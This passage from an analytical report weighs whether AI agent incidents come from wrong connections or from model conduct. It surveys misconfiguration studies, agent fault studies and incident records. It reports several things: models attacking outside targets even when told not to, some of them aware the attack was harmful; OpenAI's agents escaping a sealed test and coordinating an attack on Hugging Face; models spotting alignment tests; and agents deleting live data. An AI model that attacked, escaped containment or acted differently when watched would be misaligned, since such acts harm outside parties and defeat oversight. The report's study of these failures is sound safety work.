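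After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. These results agree with Anthropic's finding that evidence changed what the model wrote more than what it did.

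Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 look far safer here than in Anthropic's replication, where both took severe actions in about a third of runs. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions and used different scenarios, so the absolute rates are weak evidence of how often these models would attack a real network by mistake. Mythos 5 was the worst model tested in both studies, by a wide margin.

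The low rates of the newer Claude models may also be underestimates. These models' reasoning mentioned a suspected alignment test much more often than that of Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models had improved or had recognized the test. GPT-5.5 had a clean record, but like Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, it mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for not completing an attack, so it might attack more often where attacks were easier. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of samples it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

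The main causes of AISI's incident were the conduct of the models, above all Mythos 5, and a risk that AISI had knowingly taken. Faulty prompts also contributed in some runs. The incident should therefore be left out of a strict count of wiring errors. A count that allows for joint causes should include only the runs in which the faulty prompt made a difference, if anyone can identify them.

### Agents that broke out

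An incident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic's search. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an environment that was meant to be sealed, then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents in Anthropic's incidents already had an open path to the internet.

METR spent six days investigating at OpenAI and published its findings in August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Willison (2026), writing soon after the disclosure, thought the agents were looking for the solutions to their test, but METR concluded that they were trying to understand how the test was scored. METR had much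 closer access to the evidence, though 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed.

OpenAI had chosen a sealed environment, and no wrong setting at its outer boundary is known. The vulnerability gave the agents a path that nobody had intended, but if that made it a wrong connection, every successful break-in would count as one. Crane's argument about access has the same weakness. Fixing the vulnerability would have closed this route, but agents looking for a way out might have found another.

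The message board is a better candidate for a wiring error. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they could all leave messages in some shared place. If its engineers overlooked this, it was a wrong connection. The connection probably made the attack larger by letting agents work together, but it doesn't explain why they attacked.

Anthropic built a simplified version of the incident with easy vulnerabilities, so that the outcome would depend more on willingness than skill. The simulation included a message board where other agents had left notes on how to carry out the attack. None of the eight released Claude models tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in environments encouraging reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs. Because the environment was the same, the difference came from training, which suggests that the model's conduct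 was a major cause of this kind of attack. But the experiment didn't include any of OpenAI's models, and its results call for caution because Mythos 5, which didn't attack in the simulation, had already attacked real systems that it could reach.

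## What studies of misconfiguration count

We cannot tell how common wiring errors are from individual incidents, because investigators and journalists mostly write about failures that were damaging or strange. An estimate requires a large count of ordinary failures, sorted by cause, and nobody appears to have published one for wiring errors. But companies and researchers have been counting misconfigurations for well over a decade. A misconfiguration is any wrong setting in a deployed system, and some are wiring errors.

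### Support cases at a storage company

*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 misconfigurations. Customers of an unnamed data storage company reported 309 of them. The rest came from users of four free programs: the operating system CentOS, the database MySQL, the web server Apache, and OpenLDAP, which manages directories of users. The researchers randomly sampled cases resolved in the previous two years. They included only errors that users reported, so they missed any that people fixed themselves.

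At the storage company, configuration was the largest cause of customers' issues, at 31%. The customer's environment accounted for 25%, hardware failures for 20%, software bugs for 15% and gaps in users' knowledge for 9%, according to slides by Yin and colleagues.

Xu, Jin and colleagues explain in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* that the 31% covers only high-severity cases, and that configuration accounted for 27% of all the company's support cases. Two researchers worked on both studies, so this clarification is probably reliable.

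At the storage company, 13.3% of the sampled misconfigurations made the system fully unavailable, 79.9% made part of it unavailable, and 6.8% slowed it down. These figures cover misconfigurations of every severity.

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, studied when configuration errors are discovered at a storage company, apparently the same one. They call an error latent if the system does not detect it at startup. Latent errors made up 47.6% of the company's configuration issues but 75% of the high-severity ones, so a latent error was about 3.3 times as likely as any other to be severe. Latent errors also took about 30% longer to diagnose on average than the others. In one case, a setting in Squid, a program that relays web traffic, pointed to a path that did not exist. Squid first used the setting when it rotated its logs,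 days after starting, and then hung for more than seven hours. Finding the cause took 48 hours.

Wrong connections can easily be latent, since a system may not use its backup server's address until the main server fails.

Two other counts of support cases give slightly lower shares for misconfiguration. Zhou (2011), in *Yuanyuan Zhou, University of California, San Diego*, reports that misconfiguration directly caused 25% of several thousand cases at a company that supplies business systems, while software bugs caused 5%. Zhou also worked on the 546-case study, so the two counts may draw on the same company's records. *Understanding Customer Problem Troubleshooting from Storage System Logs* attributes 21% of cases to misconfiguration, 40% to hardware and 3% to bugs. The shares for misconfiguration are fairly similar across these counts, but the counts all come from a narrow part of the industry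 and may overlap.

### Questions on public forums

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World*, collected a larger set from forums, mailing lists and GitHub. They started with 168,054 questions about MySQL, Apache and other widely used programs. A keyword search reduced these to 2,313, and manual review left 823. An issue qualified only if the person asking had accepted a solution and changing a setting fixed the problem. That requirement is close to the first half of the swap test, but the researchers did not try the other half.

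They sorted the 823 cases into four root causes:

| Root cause | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding of what a setting does | 353 | 42.9% | An option makes a website's private media files public |
| Unavailable resource | 240 | 29.2% | Apache tries to reach a port where nothing is listening |
| Mismatch between components | 119 | 14.5% | An add-on does not fit the installed version of Apache |
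| Broken rule about format or values | 111 | 13.5% | Someone types a hyphen instead of an equals sign |

The studies included only misconfigurations, so these figures are shares of misconfigurations, not of all failures. The classification also ignores severity, so a question about a hobbyist's test site counts as much as one about a company's outage.

In 165 cases, a fifth of the total, a setting named a file, address or port that did not exist. Such a mistake can stop a program from working, as it did with Squid, but a wiring error can damage a file or wipe a database only if the setting points to one that exists.

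A setting that is wrong at random seldom points to a working target. If a server has five of its 65,535 ports open, a port number picked at random will be open about once in 13,000 tries. But people rarely make mistakes at random. They copy settings from another project, or pick the live address instead of the test address from the same file, and the wrong address works. Liu and colleagues' classification has no category for these mistakes. Some are probably among the 353 misunderstandings, of which 317 produced no error message.

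The private media files example would count as a wiring error under the definition used here, because the setting gave strangers access that the developer meant to block. It is one of only 36 misunderstandings that led to slow performance or a security risk. In the other 317, the software did not behave as the user expected.

### Outages at internet companies

Google's engineers write a postmortem, a review of what went wrong, after an outage. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* lists the most common triggers of outages in a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. Releases of new program versions triggered 37% of outages and changes to configuration 31%. Changes in users' behavior came next, at 9%, and hardware triggered 2%. Google describes the list as its top eight triggers, but the eight shares add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of the outages with one of these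 triggers rather than of all outages.

Google records triggers and root causes separately. A correct setting can trigger an outage by activating faulty code that nobody had used before. Google's 31% therefore covers outages triggered by a configuration change, whether or not the new setting was wrong. It matches the storage company's 31% only by coincidence.

The share at Facebook is lower. *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2021) cites a figure of 16% for production incidents to which misconfigurations contributed. The paper also notes that Facebook's engineers change its configuration thousands of times a day, much more often than its code. If they made 2,000 changes a day and one a week caused an incident, each change would have a 1 in 14,000 chance of causing one. Misconfigurations can therefore contribute to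 a large share of a company's incidents even if its engineers rarely get a setting wrong.

In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) found 597 unplanned outages at 32 popular internet services between 2009 and 2015, using 1,247 news stories and public postmortems. They counted only publicly reported outages that affected all or a significant number of users. Losing an essential function such as login or payment counted, but being unable to change a profile picture did not.

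Gunawi and colleagues studied why services with many backups still fail. They found that to recover, a system must detect the failure, switch over correctly and have a backup that works. Some systems never detected corrupt settings, and in others the switch to a backup did not handle a configuration error.

Studies count some connection failures as software bugs. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), which summarizes research on severe incidents, attributes 21% of the software bugs to changes in data format. All but one of these involved several processes or machines. Typically, an upgrade to one program changes the layout of a database table that another program still reads in the old layout. Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster file had a similar mismatch. Chen (2021), in *A Pilot Study of Cross-System Failures*, likewise argues that failures of computing infrastructure often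 come from interactions between systems. Such failures are easy to miss when counting each program's faults separately.

### Comparing the shares

The longest but weakest record is a list of 184 major technology failures since 1961. TechInformed reports that researchers at Website Planet, an online platform, compiled the list and attributed 16% of all the failures, and 24% of those in the 2020s, to errors in configuration and deployment. The category is broad enough to include Knight Capital's incomplete installation of new code, which was not simply a wrong setting.

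| Source | Failures counted | Configuration's share | Other large causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | High-severity support cases at a storage company | 31% | Customer's environment 25%, hardware 20%, bugs 15% |
| Xu and colleagues | All support cases at the same company | 27% | Not given |
| Zhou | Several thousand support cases at a business supplier | 25% | Bugs 5% |
| *Understanding Customer Problem Troubleshooting from Storage System Logs* | Storage customers' cases | 21% | Hardware 40%, bugs 3% |
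| Google | Google's outages, 2010–2017 | 31% (any change, right or wrong) | New program versions 37% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Facebook's production incidents | 16% | Not given |
| TechInformed | 184 publicized failures since 1961 | 16% (includes deployment) | Bugs 38%, security breaches and attacks 18% |

The average of the third column, about 24%, has no clear meaning because a support call, an outage and a headline are different units. A storage company may take thousands of calls for every failure that reaches the news.

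The shares also depend on how often failures have other causes. If the storage company had eliminated hardware failures, configuration's share of its severe cases would have risen from 31% to 39% (31/80) with no additional configuration mistakes. This may partly explain why configuration looks so prominent at Google, where hardware triggers hardly any outages.

A bigger problem is that most failures have several causes, and each study picks out a different one. Suppose a technician enters the wrong address for a backup server. A year later a disk fails, the system can't reach its backup, the program mishandles the error, and the service goes down. One investigator could reasonably blame the hardware, another the configuration and a third the program's code.

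Some published shares seem to contradict each other because studies can count the same failure under different causes. It Will Never Work in Theory's *simple testing can prevent most critical failures* (2014) describes an analysis of around 200 failures in distributed systems, which run across many machines. Of the catastrophic failures, 92% happened because programs mishandled non-fatal errors that the software had explicitly signaled. A wrong setting can produce such an error, so configuration may have contributed to more than the remaining 8%.

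### Settings that are legal but wrong

Most misconfigurations leave every part connected to what its builders intended. A part may be badly tuned, such as a database given too little memory, or two parts may be incompatible, such as an add-on that doesn't fit the server's version.

Yin and colleagues did not count wrong connections separately, but they did distinguish illegal settings from those that are legal but wrong. An illegal setting breaks a rule about format or values. For example, the storage company's product requires a certain name to be in lowercase, so a name with capitals is illegal. A legal setting follows the rules but is still wrong for the user's purpose. Most wiring errors that involve a setting should be in the legal group. The live database's address is valid, so checking its format would not reveal that the developer meant the test database.

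The share of failures due to legal but wrong settings is then

c × p × l

where c is the share of failures due to configuration, p is the share of misconfigurations that are mistakes in a parameter (an individual setting), and l is the share of those mistakes in which the value is legal. The published ranges are 70.0% to 85.5% for p and 46.3% to 61.9% for l. With c at 31%, they give

- 0.31 × 0.700 × 0.463 = 10.0% at the low end
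- 0.31 × 0.855 × 0.619 = 16.4% at the high end

This range is too wide, because it combines figures from different systems. The highest p is MySQL's and the highest l is CentOS's. The detailed results allow a separate calculation for each:

| System | Misconfigurations sampled | Parameter mistakes (p) | Legal values among them (l) | p × l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage company | 309 | 79.6% | 46.3% | 37% |
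| OpenLDAP | 62 | 79.0% | 46.9% | 37% |
| CentOS | 60 | 70.0% | 61.9% | 43% |
| MySQL | 55 | 85.5% | 51.1% | 44% |
| Apache | 60 | 83.4% | 54.0% | 45% |

Only the storage company has a value for c, so the estimate uses that company's row. Misconfigurations caused 27% of its support cases (c = 0.27), and 37% of those misconfigurations were legal but wrong settings, so such settings caused about 10% of all its support cases. With 309 misconfigurations in the sample, random error alone gives a range of about 8.5% to 11.4%.

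For high-severity cases, the same calculation gives 0.31 × 0.37 = 11%. This assumes that legal values account for the same share of severe misconfigurations as of the rest, which is doubtful because latent errors are much more common among the severe ones. If systems reject illegal values at startup more often than legal ones, the severe cases would contain more legal values and 11% would be too low. But illegal values can be latent too, so it isn't certain that 11% is an underestimate.

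Facebook's incidents allow a rough check of the 10% estimate. In their work on latent errors, Xu and colleagues cite a finding that 42% of the configuration errors behind Facebook's high-impact incidents were obvious ones, such as typing errors. If the other 58% were legal but wrong, and the same split held for all of Facebook's incidents, such settings would account for 0.16 × 0.58 = 9% of them. This is close to 10%, but it supports the estimate only mildly, because an obvious error can be legal and a subtle one can break a rule.

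### Why the estimate may be too high or too low

Many legal but wrong settings are cases of poor tuning. Yin and colleagues give the example of a MySQL option that saves every change immediately, which may slow the database down but doesn't connect it to anything new. In a sample of 620 configuration errors, Xu and colleagues found that between 17.5% and 53.3%, depending on the program, occurred because users had wrongly left a setting at its default. Such an error is a tuning mistake if the setting is a memory limit, but may be a wiring error if it is a server address.

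Some configuration cases may not have involved a failure. In the same sample, 17.3% to 48.5% of the issues were about users' difficulty finding or setting the right parameter. At the storage company, these would have included support calls from customers asking how to get the behavior they needed.

Legal but wrong settings account for about 10% of the storage company's cases, but only some of them connect a component to the wrong thing. No published study seems to measure that share. If it were a fifth, wiring errors of this kind would make up about 2% of the company's cases, and if it were half, about 5%. Both shares are guesses, but the true share must be well below 100% because so many of these settings are tuning mistakes.

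The calculation leaves out other wiring errors. Misconfigurations other than parameter mistakes made up 20.4% of the storage company's sample. About half of these were incompatible versions, and the other half could include wrongly connected components. If all of them were wiring errors, they would add 5.5 percentage points.

Illegal settings may also include wiring errors. Yin and colleagues found that 12.2% to 29.7% of parameter mistakes came from inconsistent values, which they classed as illegal. In their example, the web programming language PHP may open up to 400 persistent connections to a MySQL database that accepts only 300. That is a mismatch of limits, but two settings would also be inconsistent if they named different servers when they should name the same one. If every such case were a wiring error, applying this range to the storage company would add 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points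 to the total. Even with s at 1 and both additions at their maximum, the total would be about 22% of support cases.

The calculation excludes connections written into a program's code, such as OpenAI's reversed reward, because support staff would record them as bugs. Data format errors might be another omitted group. If they made up 21% of the bugs in the storage company's severe cases, as they did in the cloud incidents, they would account for another 3% of those cases. Some wrong connections may also be part of the 25% of cases that the company attributed to the customer's environment. Across the five systems, 21.7% to 57.3% of the misconfigurations involved settings outside the system under study, some of them on other machines.

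Pure wiring errors therefore seem most likely to make up a low single-digit percentage of support cases. The studies omit some kinds of cases, but each kind would have to consist largely of wiring errors to outweigh the tuning mistakes in the 10%. Including failures caused jointly by a wrong setting and weak software would raise the figure by an unknown amount, because no study checked whether better software would have kept working despite the wrong setting.

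### Biases in the records

Records that allow only one trigger per incident hide joint causes. Suppose that of 100 outages, 10 were caused by a wrong setting alone, 20 by a wrong setting combined with a bug, and 70 by things unrelated to settings. Configuration's share could range from 10% to 30%, depending on how investigators classify the 20.

Gunawi and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving each outage as many labels as the evidence supported, and at least four authors reviewed each one. But they had to work from public statements, which were often vague. When a company blamed "a configuration problem", an operator might have entered the wrong setting or a bug might have corrupted the right one. In such cases the team sensibly used only the configuration label rather than guess, so any second cause the company didn't mention is missing from the data.

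The shares also depend on whose mistakes the record covers. The storage company's support cases are problems that customers had with its products, so they consist largely of customers' own misconfigurations. If the company shipped a product with a bad setting, its staff might well have called that a bug. Google's postmortems have the opposite slant because they cover outages of Google's services, which a customer does not cause by pointing a script at the wrong database. PocketOS lost its live data when Railway's platform carried out a valid request, so the loss would not appear in a count of Railway's outages.

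People who report problems are not a random sample of those who have them. Xu and colleagues note that novices are more likely than experts to report configuration problems, and that users may not bother to report easy ones. Liu and colleagues kept only questions with an accepted answer, which probably removed the hardest cases.

Published outage reports overrepresent large companies. Gunawi and colleagues chose 32 popular services, searched the web for each one month by month, and read the first 30 results. They warn that popular services attract more headlines and that the study's counts are minimums. One service averaged 23 outages a year, mostly because the company announced so many itself. A less open company with the same problems would have looked far more reliable. ITPro's *The top three most likely reasons for a cloud outage* says that cloud providers seem to explain the cause only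 when an outage affects many customers, although most costly outages are confined to one application, service or region.

The growth of Website Planet's list probably also reflects publicity. The list has three failures from the 1960s, 61 from the 2010s and 82 from roughly the first half of the 2020s. There are now far more computers that can fail, but also far more people writing about them, and nobody can separate the two effects using a list of news stories.

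Outage data leave out harm that occurs while systems keep running. Knight Capital's servers stayed up throughout its unintended trading, and Anthropic's leak of reasoning to its graders didn't interrupt any service. Such failures are hard to notice even in ordinary software. At the storage company, 23.9% of the sampled misconfigurations caused a quiet failure, and only 15.5% produced a message that identified the mistake. A program that successfully writes to the wrong database reports no error, so the mistake is recorded only if someone later notices that the data are missing.

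## What AI fault studies and incident records count

Most of the misconfiguration studies predate AI agents. In 2026 several groups counted faults in agent software, mainly by reading the public bug reports of open-source projects. These samples are more relevant than a storage company's support calls, but a bug report may describe a fault as minor as a missing timestamp. Severe failures appear instead in incident collections, which don't record how many agents ran without trouble over the same period.

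### Four counts of faults in agents

One of the counts comes from Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*. They gathered 13,602 closed bug reports and accepted code changes from 40 projects. They then read a random sample of 385, in which frameworks, libraries, tools and applications had the same shares as in the whole collection. They sorted the faults by the part of the system involved:

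- 86 in the agent's reasoning and control
- 67 in its context and memory
- 62 in tooling, integration and actuation
- 155 in infrastructure, such as software packages that no longer fit together

These add up to 370, 15 short of the 385. The gap makes little difference, since tooling, integration and actuation accounts for 16.8% of 370 and 16.1% of 385.

A second count concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server offers the tools, and a host, such as a chat application or a coding tool, connects the model to the server. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) started with 3,282 bug reports from 279 projects. They used software to group similar reports and picked out 407 that concerned the protocol. They dropped 24 because the cause was unclear or the report doubtful. They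 gave the remaining 383 reports 419 labels, because some described more than one fault.

For *When Agents Fail* (2026), Islam, Ayon and colleagues labeled 1,268 posts and code snippets from the programming question site Stack Overflow, the code-hosting site GitHub, and the Hugging Face forums. They excluded GitHub projects that maintain agent frameworks, to focus on the agents people build with them. For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Rehman, Kashif and colleagues studied 21 projects, most of them frameworks or toolkits for building systems in which several agents work together. They narrowed 22,848 closed reports to 944 relevant ones and could identify a cause for 540 of those (57.2%).

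| Study | Items classified | Largest category | Faults in connecting parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 370 faults | Infrastructure, 41.9% | Tooling, integration and actuation, 16.8% |
| Taraghi and colleagues | 419 labels | Between server and tools, 31.7% | Between server and tools or server and host, 60.4% |
| Rehman and colleagues | 540 causes | Workflow, 29.4% | Tool integration, 11.7%; other integration, 10.4% |
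| Islam and colleagues | 1,268 posts and snippets | Logic bugs, 22.6% on Stack Overflow and 30.2% on GitHub | No such category |

The last column ranges from 17% to 60% mostly because the researchers studied different things. MCP exists to connect programs, so most faults in MCP software will involve a connection. The researchers also defined their categories differently. Rehman and colleagues' workflow category includes cases where one agent fails to pass data to the next, which other researchers might well have called integration faults.

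### Wrong connections and stopped programs

Only some integration faults are wiring errors that could do damage. In most of the others, the parts fail to connect at all, as when a wrong address leads nowhere.

Nearly all the examples that Shah and colleagues print belong there too. In seven of their nine examples for tooling, integration and actuation, something simply failed. For instance, a wrong file path kept one program from reaching its database, and a missing credential crashed another. In the other two, the program kept running, but one mixed up the text that parallel agents were producing and the other logged incorrect database statistics. The mixed-up text comes closest to a wiring error, but it was caused by poor timing, not a connection to the wrong place.

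The list of root causes supports the same conclusion. The most common, at 28.0%, is a mismatch in data formats, where one part produces data that another can't read. The two causes closest to a wrong setting, ambiguous configuration and misconfigured credentials, together make up 5.5%. In the example given for each, the agent failed to run.

Taraghi and colleagues give one example for each of 29 types of fault. In 24 of them, something failed to install, start, connect or work. Four others caused waste, delay or confusion, such as a tool that appeared twice in a list. The last is a clear wiring error. When several sessions of a coding tool used the same server, some of them began "looking at a different repository", so an agent could make a correct change to the wrong project.

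In another of the 29, a similar mix-up was harmless. Out-of-date records made a project's name appear to belong to a different repository, but the server detected that the name already existed and did not start.

One example in 29 is not an estimate, because a type of fault with 49 reports gets one example and so does a type with a single report. The labels give a better idea. Three of the 419 concern sessions that mixed up their data or kept using an old project after a change, which is 0.7%. A generous count would add every label that could easily hide a wrong but working connection:

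- incorrect connection settings between server and host (13)
- incorrect connection settings between server and tool (5)
- configuration files in the wrong place (4)
- settings that the host overwrote (1)
- tool permissions (11)

The added labels bring the total to 37, or 8.8%. Most of them describe failed connections and blocked requests, so the true share is probably much closer to 0.7% than to 8.8%.

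Wiring errors are easier to find in the multi-agent systems that Rehman and colleagues studied. In one project, an agent's memory did not pass the user's settings to its tools. The tools used a default value from the code, so the agents kept working on example.com instead of the domain the user had specified. In another, agents returned other people's data because of wrong user IDs. In a third, an agent used tools that the developer had registered for a different agent. If the developer meant to keep those tools separate, the third case had joint causes, as PocketOS did.

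Only the first of these three is an example of an integration cause. The researchers discuss the other two under security issues and tool issues. The 11.7% and 10.4% shares therefore don't set an upper limit on wiring errors, nor do they set a lower one. The researchers give four examples of causes for the two integration categories, and one is a wiring error. Applying that proportion to both categories would give 5.5% of all causes (0.25 × 22%), but four hand-picked examples could as easily have included none or two.

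In the study by Islam and colleagues, the label closest to a wrong connection is for a valid parameter with the wrong value. It accounts for 8.6% of root causes on Stack Overflow and 12.1% on GitHub, close to the 10% estimated earlier for legal but wrong settings at the storage company. It has the same weakness as that estimate, because it doesn't separate tuning mistakes from wrong connections. The study's example is a tuning mistake, in which the learning rate, which controls how fast a model changes in training, is set to 10 instead of 0.01. A database address pointing at the wrong server would get the same label.

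*LIDL* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), a smaller collection of 146 defects in software that uses language models, contains no clear case of a wrongly connected component. It describes four defects in detail. Three caused an error or kept the program from launching. In the fourth, a user asked an agent what it could do, and the agent searched the web because its developers had not written a prompt for that question.

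Wiring errors that connect a component to a working but wrong target therefore seem to make up a low single-digit percentage of reported faults in agent software. This estimate is based mainly on the MCP labels, and the examples from the other studies are loosely consistent with it. The great majority of integration faults stop the program instead.

### What bug reports leave out

These percentages describe bug reports, and the percentages for severe failures could be very different. Islam and colleagues found that 60.6% of bugs on Stack Overflow and 47.0% on GitHub caused a crash. Only 1.6% and 5.6%, respectively, failed without leaving any record of the failure. Their list of 13 known effects has no entry for deleted or leaked data, so a bug that wiped a database would have to be listed as "incorrect output" or something similar.

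A crash is also much easier to notice and report than a write that succeeds but goes to the wrong place. The effect of 27% of the GitHub bugs was unknown, so many of them could have caused harm that nobody described.

The researchers' rules for choosing reports also exclude some wiring errors. Shah and colleagues filtered out reports unrelated to a fault in the software, which made up about a third of a sample they checked by hand. These included user mistakes such as an incorrectly set up environment. The filter is sensible for a study of software quality, but a live database address in a developer's settings file is this kind of mistake, and no change to the project's code would correct it. The filter would probably have removed a report of the 87 deleted tables.

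Taraghi and colleagues likewise studied faults in the code of MCP servers, not in the models or the protocol's standard software. They included some user mistakes in a general programming category that makes up 5.3% of the labels.

In a survey, 41 people who work with MCP also rated how severe each type of fault was. The types they encountered more often were only slightly more likely to be rated severe, with a rank correlation of 0.37 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly). The fault rated most severe was a mismatch between how the host and server expect to communicate, which scored 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Poor separation between sessions, which can send an agent to the wrong project, scored 0.27. These ratings seem to reflect how much trouble a fault causes developers more than how much damage it could do.

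The share of severe failures caused by wiring errors depends on how often each kind of fault is severe, which none of these studies measured. As an invented example, suppose 200 of 10,000 faults are wiring errors. If all faults are equally likely to be severe, wiring errors cause 2% of severe failures. But if 1 in 20 wiring errors is severe and only 1 in 1,000 other faults is, wiring errors cause 10 severe failures and other faults cause about 10, so the share is about half. The bug reports are compatible with either case.

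### Collections of incidents

Incident collections select cases by harm, which leaves out harmless faults such as missing timestamps. However, each collection has its own inclusion rule, which affects how many wiring errors it counts.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. It relies heavily on news coverage, which favors events that outsiders can see. If a company accidentally grades its model's reasoning, the error may be serious, but it is less likely to be recorded as an incident because nobody has visibly been hurt. The database therefore probably undercounts such connection mistakes in training, which are among the clearest wiring errors known.

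One set of cause labels for AI incidents records whether an AI or a person was the main cause, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. If an agent deletes a live database, the label could be "AI, unintentional, after deployment" whether the agent ignored an instruction or somebody gave it the wrong address. An older set names technical failures and usefully lets labelers mark a cause as known or only possible, but news stories rarely describe a system's connections in enough detail to choose between causes.

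The OECD's incident monitor builds its entries automatically from news stories. This lets it cover many more events, but the causes it records are often those journalists heard first, which can bias the count in either direction. Its entry on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, overstated the role of the wrong connection. A count based on the first stories about the deleted Swedish television season would have treated a human error as an AI failure.

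METR has compiled 44 incidents in which agents acted against their developers' intent. This criterion is useful for studying how models misbehave, but it selects incidents by the model's conduct. It would probably exclude a case in which an agent followed its instructions exactly and wiped the live database because somebody gave it the wrong address. An incident caused by both a wiring error and the agent's own misconduct could still qualify. A low share of wiring errors among the 44 would therefore be weak evidence of how common they are.

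*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security vendor Cyera, draws on a larger collection. It reviews more than 7,200 publicly reported incidents and identifies 344 verified cases of damage relevant to businesses between September 2023 and May 2026. In 188 of these, an AI system directly harmed an organization without any outside attacker. Excluding attacks helps identify wiring errors, because the two can look the same in the swap test.

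Cyera's categories don't separate wrong connections from bad conduct, though. NHI Mgmt Group's *agent inflicted damage is reshaping enterprise ai governance* gives the size of two of them. One has 59 incidents of poor access control and of agents getting around guardrails or gaining extra privileges. The other has 137 incidents of real-world damage, such as deletions and financial harm. The total of 196 is more than the 188 cases without an attacker, so either the categories overlap or they include some of the other 156 cases. Many incidents could fit both, because the first category describes how an incident happened and the second describes the damage it did.

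The category of 59 incidents mixes excessive access with agents' own misconduct, so 59 is not a count of wiring errors either. A deletion caused by a wrong database address might be among the 137 instead.

Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if a high total leads customers to think agents often cause damage. The effect on the share of wiring errors is harder to predict. Cyera also sells software for managing identities and access, which gives it a reason to emphasize excessive permissions. But the term "agent-inflicted damage" focuses on the agent, and Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem* compares AI systems to insiders with privileged access and their own judgment. Anyone who starts from that comparison will tend to look for what the agent did wrong, and may not ask whether another agent with the same connections would have done the same. On balance, the labels probably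 understate wiring errors.

### The swap test applied to the AI incidents

More is known about each of the cases from earlier sections, so they can be classified more carefully. The table includes those that destroyed or exposed real data, targeted people or organizations outside a test, or affected the training of a released model. It leaves out the GPT-2 sign error and Google's small training run, which were experiments, and the goblins, which did little harm. It also leaves out the Swedish television season and the deleted Reddit post, because there is no good evidence that an AI agent was responsible. The component in these cases is the model, so "model flaw" means a flaw in the component.

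| Incident | Would the intended connection have prevented it? | Would a different model have helped? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 deleted tables | Yes | Probably not | Wiring error |
| Replit | Yes | Yes | Joint cause |
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes | Joint cause |
| Claude Opus 5 and the shadow database | It was already in place | Probably | Model flaw |
| Passwords leaked during a code review | Yes | Probably | Joint cause |
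| Tables deleted by Antigravity | It was already in place | Probably | Model flaw |
| Anthropic's graders reading the model's reasoning | Yes, if it did harm | No | Wiring error |
| OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning | Yes, if it did harm | No | Wiring error |
| Opus 4.6 unable to end its test | Yes | Perhaps | Wiring error, narrowly |
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | Yes | Usually | Joint cause |
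| Mythos 5 and the PyPI package | Yes | Yes | Joint cause |
| Anthropic's research model and its neighbors | Yes | With some models | Joint cause |
| AISI's tests with open internet access | It was already in place | Yes | Model flaw |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Unclear | Probably | Undecidable |

The tally is four wiring errors, six joint causes, three model flaws and one undecidable case.

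The Hugging Face case can't be classified without knowing whether OpenAI's engineers overlooked the shared place where the agents left messages. If they overlooked it, the failure had a joint cause, but if they knew about it, the cause was most likely a model flaw.

The four wiring errors are all less clear than a reversed cable. In the two training cases, the wrong connection is certain, but nobody has shown how much harm it did. The only evidence for the 87 deleted tables is one brief account. The Opus 4.6 incident could instead count as a joint cause, which would reduce the wiring errors to three and raise the joint causes to seven.

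The answers in the second column are mostly judgment. Comparisons of several models in similar situations exist only for the AISI tests and three of the Anthropic incidents. The choice of model made a large difference in all four, which is some reason to expect that more experiments would reclassify cases from wiring errors to joint causes.

These 14 incidents cannot yield a rate because they were selected, many because a wrong connection seemed to be involved and the others mainly because they resemble those. Four of the 14 (29%) are wiring errors, but that figure would change with a different selection or way of counting. Counting Anthropic's four test incidents, which share a supplier, as one incident with a joint cause would leave 11 incidents, with three wiring errors and four joint causes. Counting the leaked reasoning once for each of the three models it affected would instead add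 two wiring errors.

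## The argument that connections matter more than models

In six of the 14 AI incidents, correcting either the connection or the model could have prevented the harm. Someone deciding which to work on might still favor connections, by an argument like this:

1. Wrong connections and settings cause a large share of severe failures in conventional systems.
2. AI agents connect to the world in the same ways.
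3. A component that meets its specification is not the cause of a failure.
4. So effort spent on connections prevents more severe harm than effort spent on models.

The fourth statement is the conclusion, but it needs its own support because a common cause of failure can be difficult to remove.

### Frequent failures and costly failures

The best evidence for the first premise comes from the storage company, where misconfigurations accounted for 27% of all support cases and 31% of high-severity ones. A misconfiguration case was therefore about 1.2 times as likely as any other case to be high-severity. But most misconfigurations were probably not wrong connections, which seem to make up only a low single-digit percentage of the company's cases. So the premise is well supported for settings in general but poorly supported for connections alone.

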